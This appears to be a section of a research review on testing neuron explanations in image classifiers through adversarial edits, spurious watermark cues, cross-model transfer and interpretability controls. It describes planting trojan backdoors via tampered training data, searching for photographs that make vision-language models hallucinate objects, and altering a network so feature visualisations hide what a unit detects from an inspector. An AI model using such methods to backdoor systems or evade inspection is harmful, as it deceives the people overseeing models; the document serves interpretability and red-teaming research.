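I would be careful about generalizing from the published examples, because the igloo worked on one corridor and Hernandez and colleagues developed each of their attacks for a single photograph. A researcher who tried enough photographs could find such an example even if the edit worked on only one in 50. I don't know whether this happened, and the igloo did work at several positions and sizes in its corridor, but a single picture can't rule it out.

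The right measure depends on the purpose. An attacker who can choose the photograph needs the patch to work only once, but a tester who wants to state a rule such as "cats make photocopiers look like printers" needs it to work on most photocopiers.

### One watermark, many networks

SNAFUE was tested on a single network, so its results don't show whether its patches work on others. The cleanest test is to give the same edit to many networks, and a flaw in ImageNet makes this possible. Many of its training photographs for the class "carton", a cardboard box, have a Chinese watermark across the middle, often with the name of a carton factory. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) put a transparent Chinese watermark with different wording on every ImageNet validation photograph and tested a wide range of models. The table gives the changes in percentage points for some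 of them.

| Model | Training pictures | Accuracy, all classes | Average probability of "carton", all photographs | Accuracy on photographs of cartons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | −26.7 | +7.56 | +40 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | −6.2 | +0.82 | +34 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's web collection | −4.4 | +0.01 | +12 |
| CLIP, ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B, a public web collection | −3.6 | +0.03 | +16 |
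| Average of all the models in the comparison | various | −10.7 | +1.74 | +26.7 |

The watermark lowered the accuracy of every model and made every model better at recognising cartons. By that standard, the edit transfers extremely well.

The third column of numbers is less impressive than it looks, though, because beyond the published examples the edits lower accuracy more readily than they produce the particular wrong answer an attacker wants. ResNet-50 lost 26.7 points of accuracy, but the probability of "carton" rose by only 7.56 points, so most of the new errors probably went to other classes. The watermark hardly ever makes CLIP label a goldfish as a carton. It mainly helps CLIP recognize pictures that do show a carton. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, so a gain of 12 points comes from six photographs.

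Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, looked at the neurons behind this. They watermarked 998 photographs with random strings of seven characters in Chinese, Latin or Hindi script, or seven digits, and tested 20 networks trained on ImageNet. For each last-layer neuron and each class score, they calculated how often a watermarked photograph produces a higher value than a clean one. A result of 0.5 means the neuron or score doesn't distinguish them, and 1 means the watermarked photograph always produces the higher value.

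Nearly all the networks had class scores that reacted strongly to Chinese characters. In GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), 285 of the 1,000 class scores did. The affected classes include "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", and ResNet-50 may have assigned some of its other misclassified images to these classes. Several networks also had neurons that separated watermarked from clean photographs almost perfectly.

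The other scripts, which serve as controls, had a much weaker effect. The classes that responded most to them, such as "web site" and "book jacket", are naturally connected with text. So the networks respond to Chinese characters in particular, not just to marks on a picture.

The sensitivity also carries over to new tasks. Developers often keep a trained network and replace only its last layer. Bykov and colleagues did this with a DenseNet-161, and the new classes were sensitive to the watermarks too. Leaving out the 0.5% of last-layer neurons that reacted most strongly to the watermarks reduced this sensitivity considerably, and leaving out as many as 10% had no significant effect on accuracy.

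### Photographs that nobody edited

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) tested whether networks also make such errors on unedited photographs, with no added watermark or pasted cat. For *Spurious Features Everywhere*, they collected real photographs that show a spurious cue without the object associated with it. One set shows bird feeders with no hummingbird. A feeder is visible in about 15% of ImageNet's training photographs of hummingbirds.

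To find the cues, the researchers used principal component analysis to identify, for each class, combinations of last-layer neurons whose contributions to the class score vary together across the training photographs. One person inspected ten combinations per class, which took about 13 hours for all of ImageNet, and a second person checked the results. The two agreed on 322 spurious cues in 233 classes. Singla and Feizi, who had looked at single neurons, did not find the bird feeder cue.

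This is the closest thing to a large test of this report's method. The researchers identified a cue from the network's last layer and predicted that the cue alone would produce the class. To check, they ranked nine million photographs by how strongly each activated the combination. For classes such as "koala" (green plants) and "freight car" (graffiti), they found dozens of photographs without the object that four networks all assigned to the class. Some photographs of bees on a feeder were classified as "hummingbird", even though "bee" is an ImageNet class.

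They collected 75 photographs for each of 100 of the cues and tested many more models. For the hummingbird class, the score is the chance that a model gives "hummingbird" a higher probability for a random photograph of a hummingbird than for a random one of an empty feeder. The scores are then averaged over the 100 classes. A model that ignores the cues would score 1.

| Model | Training pictures | Score |
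|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 with adversarial training | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.63 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.80 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k first, then the 1,000 classes | 0.91 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.85 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k first, then the 1,000 classes | 0.92 |
| ViT-L from CLIP | LAION-2B | 0.91 |

Neuhaus and colleagues kept a photograph only if at least two of four chosen networks had already misclassified it. The four include the adversarially trained ResNet50 in the table and a smaller ConvNeXt, so their scores are bound to look bad. Neuhaus and colleagues also searched through millions of photographs to find these ones. The results therefore establish that networks make these errors on real pictures, but not how often the errors would occur in ordinary photography.

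A model's reliance on a cue can also show when ordinary images lack it. None of ImageNet's validation photographs of cartons has the watermark, and ResNet-50 recognises only 48% of them, compared with 76% of photographs overall.

There is hardly any evidence of this kind for objects chosen through single neurons. For example, nobody seems to have placed a real cradle in a street and photographed the result.

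### Do different networks have the same neurons?

If two networks contain the same neuron with the same influence on the output, an edit aimed at it should work on both. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compared eight vision models, including classifiers, image generators and CLIP, and counted two neurons as a match when their activations rose and fell together across many pictures and places within them. Typically about 50 concepts, such as contours, colours and parts of objects, turned up in all the models being compared. The models had learned from different collections of pictures, so some neurons seem to recur because the visual world itself contains edges and red things.

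In language models, matches are rare. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five models with the same design and the same training text that differed only in their random starting weights. For each neuron, they found the most similar neuron in each of the other models and subtracted the similarity that random mixtures of neurons would reach:

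excess correlation = average best match among real neurons − average best match among random mixtures

In a medium-sized GPT-2, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) had an excess correlation above 0.5. In a smaller model, 4.2% did. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary, but any reasonable one would leave most neurons without a counterpart. The neurons that did have one usually had a clear meaning. According to *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), switching off these shared neurons also changed the model's predictions much more than switching off the others.

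Larger models have more shared neurons, but a smaller proportion of them. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied language models with up to 30 billion weights and vision models with up to 5 billion. They matched two neurons only if each was the other's best match. The number of matches followed a power law:

shared neurons = constant × (total neurons)^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

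With α = 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so the shared proportion falls by 60%. Untrained networks had very few matches, and the number of matches didn't grow steadily with network size.

Their explanation combines superposition with the idea that some features are more useful than others. Suppose the usefulness of the r-th most useful feature is proportional to r^−β, with β above 1, and that the network has a limited budget for giving features their own neurons, which grows in proportion to the number of neurons, N. Under the best allocation, the number of features with their own neurons grows as N^(1/β), which is slower than N. Every network gives the most useful features their own neurons, but different networks mix the remaining features differently.

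If this is right, the shared neurons should become easier to describe as models grow, while the rest stay polysemantic. Dravid and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 whether the 20 pictures that most activated each neuron in CLIP models showed one coherent thing. The proportion of neurons judged coherent rose with model size for shared neurons and fell for the others. These judgements are a rough measure, but an indirect measure for language models showed a similar trend.

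A neuron that fires for both ice and clean rooms gives an attacker an unexpected trigger, but this kind of neuron differs from network to network. A neuron that recurs across networks tends to have one meaning, and an attacker can exploit it only if the networks also share a mistaken connection between that meaning and an output. Matching activations don't show whether the networks share that connection.

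### Is shared training data the reason?

Mu and Andreas thought some edits transferred because the networks shared training photographs, and that the igloo edit didn't because it relied on a quirk of one network. Casper and colleagues sort SNAFUE's discoveries in a similar way. They think biases in the photographs explain why cats change the output from "envelope" to "carton" and why small children change it from "tandem bicycle" to "tricycle". They think the way this network represents things explains why black and white birds lead to "killer whale", parallel lines to "spatula" and red cars to "fiddler crab".

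The division is plausible, but it rests on what seems natural to a person, and they didn't try the patches on a second network. Killer whales are black and white in almost every photograph, so any network trained on those photographs might rely on the pattern. In that case, the bird edits would transfer as well as the cat edits.

The watermark is the best evidence that these flaws come from the training data. CLIP never trained on ImageNet's carton class, yet it has a weaker version of the same flaw, and Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, one of the collections used to train CLIP models. The bird feeders also support this explanation. ImageNet-21k has separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so training on it encourages a network to distinguish a feeder from a hummingbird. This training noticeably raised the scores of ConvNeXt-L and ViT-B without any change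 to their design, but "flagpole" and "bookshop" remained strongly affected. The larger collection also changes much more than the labels for feeders.

The five GPT-2 models were trained on identical text, but nearly all of their neurons differed. Models trained on the same data can make the same error without sharing a neuron, because different combinations of neurons can store the same association. An attacker who learns from one network that feeders suggest hummingbirds can use this on other networks, but the neuron's number and everything else it fires for will probably be useless there.

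### What is known about newer models

No known published study has tested neuron-guided pasted objects on models from 2026. For models that answer questions about pictures, the latest typographic attacks date from 2025. The closest test with objects instead of words, *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), searched for real photographs that make a model answer "yes" to questions such as "Can you see a leopard in this image?" when there is no leopard.

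The search started in one of two ways, neither of which used neuron explanations. In one, a language model wrote 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object. In the other, a program adjusted the input of an image generator until the model under attack detected the object in the picture but a separate object detector did not. Both searches then retrieved similar photographs from a web collection and kept those that fooled the model. Across 380 kinds of object and three models, the searches found about 950,000 photographs. Some of the pairings make sense, such as sheet music for "cello", while others are odd, such as beads for "leopard", perhaps because some beads have a leopard pattern. People who checked a sample found that 5% of the photographs did contain the object, and they couldn't decide about another 8%.

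Augustin and colleagues then showed the photographs to other models. On average, the photographs fooled Prismatic, an older model, 60% of the time when it used a CLIP image encoder, but fooled Qwen2-VL only 18% to 19% of the time and Llama 3.2-VL 11%. Those last two models recognised objects that were present about as often as the others did, so they weren't simply more inclined to answer "no". On a harder set of photographs that had already fooled both of them, GPT-4o-mini wrongly answered "yes" 23% of the time.

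PaliGemma, one of the three models in the search, uses a picture network called SigLIP. Its photographs fooled the version of Prismatic that uses CLIP more often than the version that also uses SigLIP (60% against 44% for the photographs that began with written descriptions). Success on a second model seems to depend more on how easily that model is misled than on what it has in common with the first.

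Comparing the two kinds of search also roughly tests the idea that quirks of one model don't transfer to others. The written descriptions rely on associations that anyone might have, while the optimised pictures exploit one model. Photographs found from the descriptions transferred better in 22 of 24 comparisons, as the idea predicts, but the difference was never more than 11 percentage points and often only one to four. One possible reason for the small difference is that both searches end by retrieving real photographs by their similarity in CLIP, which may lose much of what was specific to the attacked model.

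## Does a successful edit show that the explanation was right?

When an igloo turned "corridor" into "clean room", the result matched what Mu and Andreas had predicted from a neuron's formula. Someone who takes this as proof of the formula is reasoning as follows:

1. The neuron fires for ice.
2. The neuron raises the score for "clean room".
3. Adding an igloo should therefore push the network towards "clean room".
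4. The network does answer "clean room".
5. So the explanation of the neuron is right.

The last step doesn't follow, because a wrong explanation can also produce a correct prediction. A success counts in favour of the explanation only if it would have been less likely without it. Bayes' rule gives the amount:

odds after the test = odds before × (chance of success if the explanation is right ÷ chance of success if it is wrong)

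Suppose a tester thinks an explanation is equally likely to be right or wrong, and expects the edit to work 40% of the time if it is right. If the edit would work only 4% of the time when the explanation is wrong, a success raises the odds that it is right to 10 to 1. But if the edit would work 30% of the time anyway, because almost any large object would change the answer that often, the odds rise only to 4 to 3. The tester can use good controls to find out which case applies.

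A last-layer neuron's class weights already show which outputs it favours, so only the claim about what triggers it is in doubt. The tester can check that claim by recording the neuron's activation before and after the edit. The changed answer also shows that the edit as a whole has a large enough effect to matter.

### How an edit can succeed with a wrong explanation

The pasted object may change the output through other neurons. In the flagpole example, "car park" led "harbour" by 2 points before the edit. Suppose real flagpoles shift the balance 3 points towards "harbour". The table shows two ways this could happen.

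| Points from the mast neuron | Points from other neurons | Harbour's lead after the edit | Harbour's lead with the mast neuron held at its old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

After the edit, the model answers "harbour" in both rows. Holding the mast neuron at its activation from before the edit restores "car park" in the first row but not in the second, where the edit would have worked without this neuron.

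For a neuron in the last layer, the tester can calculate its effect on the answer from the class weights. For an earlier neuron, they have to rerun the network with its activation held fixed, and later layers may compensate. Other neurons may do the same job, like the six that make Llama follow "an" with a vowel, so it makes sense to hold whole groups fixed as well. The reverse test is to leave the photograph unedited and raise the neuron to the activation it had after the edit, which shows whether the neuron can change the answer by itself.

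Researchers disagree about how far to trust such interventions. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that replacing part of a model's activations along a chosen direction can create an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion would also include intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. Holding one neuron at a recorded value is probably less risky because it doesn't require searching for a direction, but it can still produce a combination of activations that no real photograph would.

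The object may also be fair evidence for the new answer, as a military vehicle was for "amphibian, amphibious vehicle". To check this, the tester can paste in patches cut from pictures of the target class and compare the results. If an igloo produces "clean room" far more often than pieces of real clean rooms do, the igloo's resemblance to a clean room probably isn't the whole reason. In the SNAFUE search, the target-class patches did better than the misleading ones. The tester can also ask people who haven't seen the network's answer to name the edited picture.

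A published success may be one of many attempts. If each edit has a 5% chance of working for reasons unrelated to the explanation, a researcher who tries 40 objects can expect two such successes. Reporting every attempt addresses this problem. It also helps to choose the object and the predicted answer in advance, and to count successes on photographs that weren't used to make that choice.

Finally, random neurons might do just as well. Researchers can test this by repeating the procedure with neurons picked at random. When Gandelsman and colleagues did this for CLIP, the errors almost disappeared. This is good evidence that the choice of neurons mattered, although it doesn't confirm the description of any particular neuron.

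Mu and Andreas, Goh and colleagues, Hernandez and colleagues, and Gandelsman and colleagues all made neuron-based edits, but none of them used all of these controls. The most important missing control is holding the neuron fixed, because the others can't show that the neuron itself caused the change.

### Why a failed edit doesn't refute the explanation

An edit can fail even if the explanation is right. The flagpole edit would have failed if the flagpoles had raised the mast neuron's activation by only half as much. An edit may also fail because the object is too small or activates its own class, or because other neurons offset the change.

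The prediction therefore depends on the explanation and on several assumptions about the picture and the rest of the network. A failure shows that something in this combination is wrong, but not what. Recording the neuron's activation narrows it down:

| Neuron's activation | Network's answer | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Changes as predicted | The object is a trigger, and the neuron may have caused the change |
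| Rises | Stays the same | The object is a trigger, but the total effect was too small |
| Doesn't rise | Changes as predicted | The edit worked through something else |
| Doesn't rise | Stays the same | The description is wrong or too broad, or this picture of the object is a poor example |

In the third row, the attack succeeds but the explanation fails. A researcher who looks only at the answers would count this case as evidence for the explanation.

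### One neuron with several apparent meanings

Researchers often describe a neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) show that this method can be badly misleading. BERT is a language model that converts a sentence into a list of numbers, and they studied the 768 neurons in its last layer that produce this list.

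Researchers ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through the model. The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. The top passages from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and the top sentences from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone with only one of these collections would probably have given the neuron a clear and confident description.

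To see how common this is, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated a neuron. Others contained the sentences that scored highest along a random direction, which is a random mixture of all the neurons. The rest contained random sentences. Two people judged each set.

| Source of the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both people found a pattern |
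|---|---|---|
| A neuron | 25 | 80% |
| A random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random choice | 29 | 14% |

Random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons. The neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar lists of numbers, so the ten that lie furthest in any direction often share a topic, even if the direction doesn't represent that topic. The four collections of sentences also occupy different regions, so the shared topic differs between collections. The people judging the sentences contributed too. One found patterns in about half of the sets, while another found an average of 1.6 patterns per set.

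Some meanings did hold up in all four collections. For 1.9% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent in every collection as the neuron's activation rose. This is far more than chance would produce, but within a single collection the share was between 23% and 30%, so most of the apparent links found in one collection didn't appear in all of the other three.

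These results seem to conflict with those of Bau and colleagues, who found that random mixtures of an image network's neurons matched far fewer concepts than the individual neurons did. Both the networks and the tests are very different. Bau and colleagues compared activations with labels across a whole collection of images, which relies less on imagination than asking people what ten examples have in common.

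Input edits should test a neuron's description on text from a different source. A song title might activate neuron 221 in another Quora question but not in a novel.

### Pictures that misrepresent a neuron

Feature visualisation, which helped Carter and colleagues find the baseball, can also mislead. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered InceptionV1 so that its visualisations showed something unrelated to how it handles photographs. To disguise the unit that computes the score for "feather", for example, someone could replace it with a small circuit that works like this:

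1. A classifier checks whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic picture of the kind that feature visualisation produces.
2. If it is a photograph, the circuit passes on the activation of the original feather unit.
3. If it is a synthetic picture, the circuit passes on the activation of a unit for doughnuts.

Feature visualisation then produces a doughnut, although the unit still responds to feathers in photographs. The researchers disguised every output unit this way, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make a unit's visualisation show the Mona Lisa. With a different method, they made the visualisations of all 512 neurons in a ResNet-50 layer look nearly identical without changing the model's accuracy.

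A tester who sees the doughnut and pastes one into a photograph will get no response from the unit and will have no reason to try a feather. Someone who controls the model and knows which method an inspector will use could exploit this to hide a flaw.

Few people would build such a circuit, so the researchers also examined an unaltered InceptionV1. They compared its activations on a visualisation of a class with its activations on photographs of that class. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the network, the visualisations scored close to 0. In those layers, a visualisation of a cat produced activations about as unlike those for photographs of cats as photographs of pizza did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

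Geirhos and colleagues also proved a general limit on what feature visualisation can tell us about a neural network's unit. The method searches for the input that activates the unit most, and it can also search for the one that activates it least. Someone who knows only these two inputs and their activations can't guarantee a better prediction for other inputs than the midpoint of the two activations, because two units can share the same highest and lowest points and differ everywhere in between. If activations range from 0 to 10, a guess of 5 is never wrong by more than 5, and no other rule has a smaller maximum error.

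This is a worst-case result, and the units in real networks may be much more predictable. But a tester who relies on that is assuming something they can't confirm from the visualisation.

The researchers recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis. Carter and colleagues' baseball work fits this advice fairly well, because they tested their idea on photographs. The test's success confirms that a baseball can mislead the network, whether or not the visualisation that suggested the idea was accurate.

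### Meanings that change with the strength of the activation

Mu and Andreas's formulas describe only the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided all of a neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges and searched for a separate formula for each. They mainly studied the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365.

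Some neurons had related meanings throughout. Neuron 455 responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. But neuron 368 responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. When the researchers inspected 128 neurons and considered all five ranges, they judged about 85% polysemantic, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas had found at the top. (They warn that such judgements are subjective.)

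Some ranges have no real meaning. In the lowest range, 93% of the formulas were vague combinations such as "black or blue or grey", compared with 37% in the second range and almost none in the upper three. The search produced the same kind of formula on untrained networks, so this is what it returns when there is nothing to find.

The weaker activations also affect the network's answers. Removing the activations in a single range changed 9.7% to 13.8% of predictions, depending on the range. Removing the top 0.5% of activations, which the usual formulas describe, changed 12.9% of predictions.

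The class score depends on a neuron's average activation over the whole picture. A pasted object may raise that average by producing moderate activations in many places, and the usual formula doesn't cover the causes of these moderate activations. An attacker could therefore succeed with an object that isn't in the formula, or follow the formula and get only a weak response.

### Would a better search produce better explanations?

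Another possible weakness is Mu and Andreas's beam search, which can miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that always finds it, at least among formulas of up to three concepts that add one concept at a time.

For each partial formula, their program calculates the highest and lowest scores that it could reach with more concepts added. For example, if formulas beginning with "water" can't score above 0.14 and another candidate is certain to lead to at least 0.15, the program can discard every formula that begins with "water" without testing any. On the Broden photographs, the search took about 96 minutes per neuron, roughly as long as the original beam search.

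| Network | Neurons for which beam search missed the best formula | Average score of beam search's formula for these neurons | Average score of the best formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

(La Rosa and Gilpin also count a formula as missed if it has the same score but joins the concepts differently.)

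The scores barely improve, so the search was not the main reason the formulas matched the neurons poorly. Better formulas can still prevent mistakes. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit or flower) and not dining room". This suggests that a dining room would stop the neuron from responding to a ball pit, but no photograph in the collection shows a ball pit in a dining room. The guaranteed search returned "(flower and not dining room) or ball pit", which does not have that implication.

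"Optimal" here means only that no other allowed formula overlaps better with the neuron's activations on these photographs. The proof doesn't show that the concepts cause the neuron to fire, or that the formula holds for other photographs.

### Planting flaws to test the tools

Nobody has a list of the correct explanations for an ordinary network, but researchers can plant a flaw themselves and check whether an interpretability tool helps people find it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and planted 12 trojans in it by training it further on data they had tampered with. Each trojan was a learned link between a trigger and a wrong answer.

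| Type of trojan | How the researchers tampered with the training data | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Pasted a small picture into 1 in 3,000 photographs and changed the label | Smiley face → bullfrog | 92% to 98% |
| Style | Redrew 1 in 3,000 photographs in a certain texture and changed the label | Elephant skin → ice cream | 82% to 100% |
| Natural feature | Changed the label of about 1 in 1,500 photographs, all of which already showed a certain object | Fork → cicada | 31% to 43% |

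Each type included four trojans. Half of the patch and style trojans worked on any photograph, while the others worked only on photographs of a particular class. For instance, a green star produced "orangutan" only on a picture of a wallet. The extra training lowered the network's ordinary accuracy by 2.9 percentage points.

The researchers first tested 16 saliency tools, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the model's answer. They gave each tool photographs that already contained a patch trigger and compared the highlighted area with the patch's true position. Most of the tools did not reliably beat a simple program that marks edges. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the picture and records how the output changes, consistently did better.

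This was an easy test, because a tester who already has pictures with the trigger has done much of the work of finding it. The main experiment used tools that create or select pictures without being given the trigger. For each trojan, each tool supplied ten pictures meant to reveal what produces the wrong answer, and people tried to pick the true trigger from eight options. The researchers surveyed 1,000 people, with a separate group of 100 for each of the nine tools and another 100 for all the tools together.

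| Tool | How it makes pictures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TABOR | Optimises a small region to reconstruct a trigger | Among the worst |
| Feature visualisation built from waves, for last-layer neurons or for the class score | Maximises the activation or score | Among the worst |
| Feature visualisation drawn by a small network, for last-layer neurons | Maximises a neuron's activation | Worse than the same method for the class score |
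| Feature visualisation drawn by a small network, for the class score | Maximises the score of the wrong answer | Among the best |
| Pixel-level adversarial patch | Optimises the pixels of a patch | In between |
| Feature-level adversaries, two versions | Optimise an image generator | Among the best |
| SNAFUE | Finds ordinary pictures that resemble feature-level adversaries | Among the best |

Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. People averaged no more than 50% correct with any of the tools, and none of the tools worked for the style trojans. The group that saw pictures from all nine tools did best, but not by a statistically significant margin.

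### Why pictures of neurons helped so little

The visualisations of last-layer neurons come closest to the method behind the igloo and the baseball. For each wrong answer, Casper and colleagues doubled the activation of one neuron at a time on ordinary photographs, and visualised the ten that raised that answer's score most on average. People learned less from these pictures than from pictures made directly for the class score.

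The researchers suggest two reasons: a network usually detects a trigger through a pattern across several neurons, and a neuron's visualisation often shows things unrelated to the trigger. How they chose neurons may also have contributed. A neuron that fires only for the smiley face has an activation of zero on photographs without one, and doubling zero changes nothing, so the procedure would not select that neuron.

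The benchmark didn't test Mu and Andreas's logical formulas or MILAN's written descriptions, so it leaves open whether neuron explanations can reveal trojans. Some methods in the benchmark found flaws without explaining any neuron, and they did better than the neuron pictures.

Casper and colleagues caution that twelve trojans are a small sample and that the results may depend on the survey's design. They add that planted trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, which may make them easier to find than natural flaws.

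### The competition that followed

The researchers then held a competition based on the benchmark, asking for new methods to help people identify trojans. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes four of the entries, which set a new record on the benchmark. But the organisers conclude that helping people diagnose trojans reliably is still difficult.

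The competition also included four trojans whose triggers the organisers kept secret. *TextCAVs* (2024), which describes the third-place entry, reports that its tool helped to identify all four. The tool starts from words instead of pictures. It uses CLIP to convert each concept in a list supplied by a language model into a direction in the classifier's activations, then estimates how much a change in that direction would affect a class score. A person can then notice suspicious associations, such as "fork" strongly supporting "cicada".

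This result is encouraging for descriptions in words, although four trojans are too few to estimate a success rate. The concepts also correspond to directions across many neurons, so the result doesn't support explanations of single neurons in particular. A trigger can stand out only if the list contains it or something similar.

Research on planted flaws continues, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites both the benchmark and the competition.

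### What a tester learns from finding nothing

If a tester finds a patch that makes a network misclassify most photographs of a class, the flaw is real even if the explanation that led to the patch was wrong. The tester can confirm the flaw by counting errors on new photographs, without examining any neurons. A successful edit is therefore much stronger evidence that the network has a flaw than that the explanation was right.

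A search that finds nothing says much less. Some of the correct answers in the survey must have been lucky guesses, which a simple formula can correct for:

share correct = share who recognise the trigger + (share who don't) ÷ 8

If half of the answers are correct, about 43% of people recognised the trigger. No tool did better than this.

Suppose a tester examines 200 networks, 100 of which have a trojan, and finds 43% of the trojans with no false alarms. Of the 157 networks in which the tester found nothing, 57 still have a trojan. Finding nothing therefore lowers the chance that a network has a trojan only from 50% to 36%.

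Even this is optimistic, because a real tester doesn't get a list of eight possible triggers. A network can also have many flaws, as SNAFUE's results for similar classes suggest, so finding and repairing one doesn't show how many remain.

Testers can make an empty result more informative by measuring how many flaws their search misses. They could plant various flaws in copies of the network, have colleagues who don't know the triggers run the same search, and report how many flaws the colleagues find. If they find nine out of ten, an empty result on the original network would be fairly reassuring about flaws of the same kind, but less so about natural flaws, which are probably harder to find.
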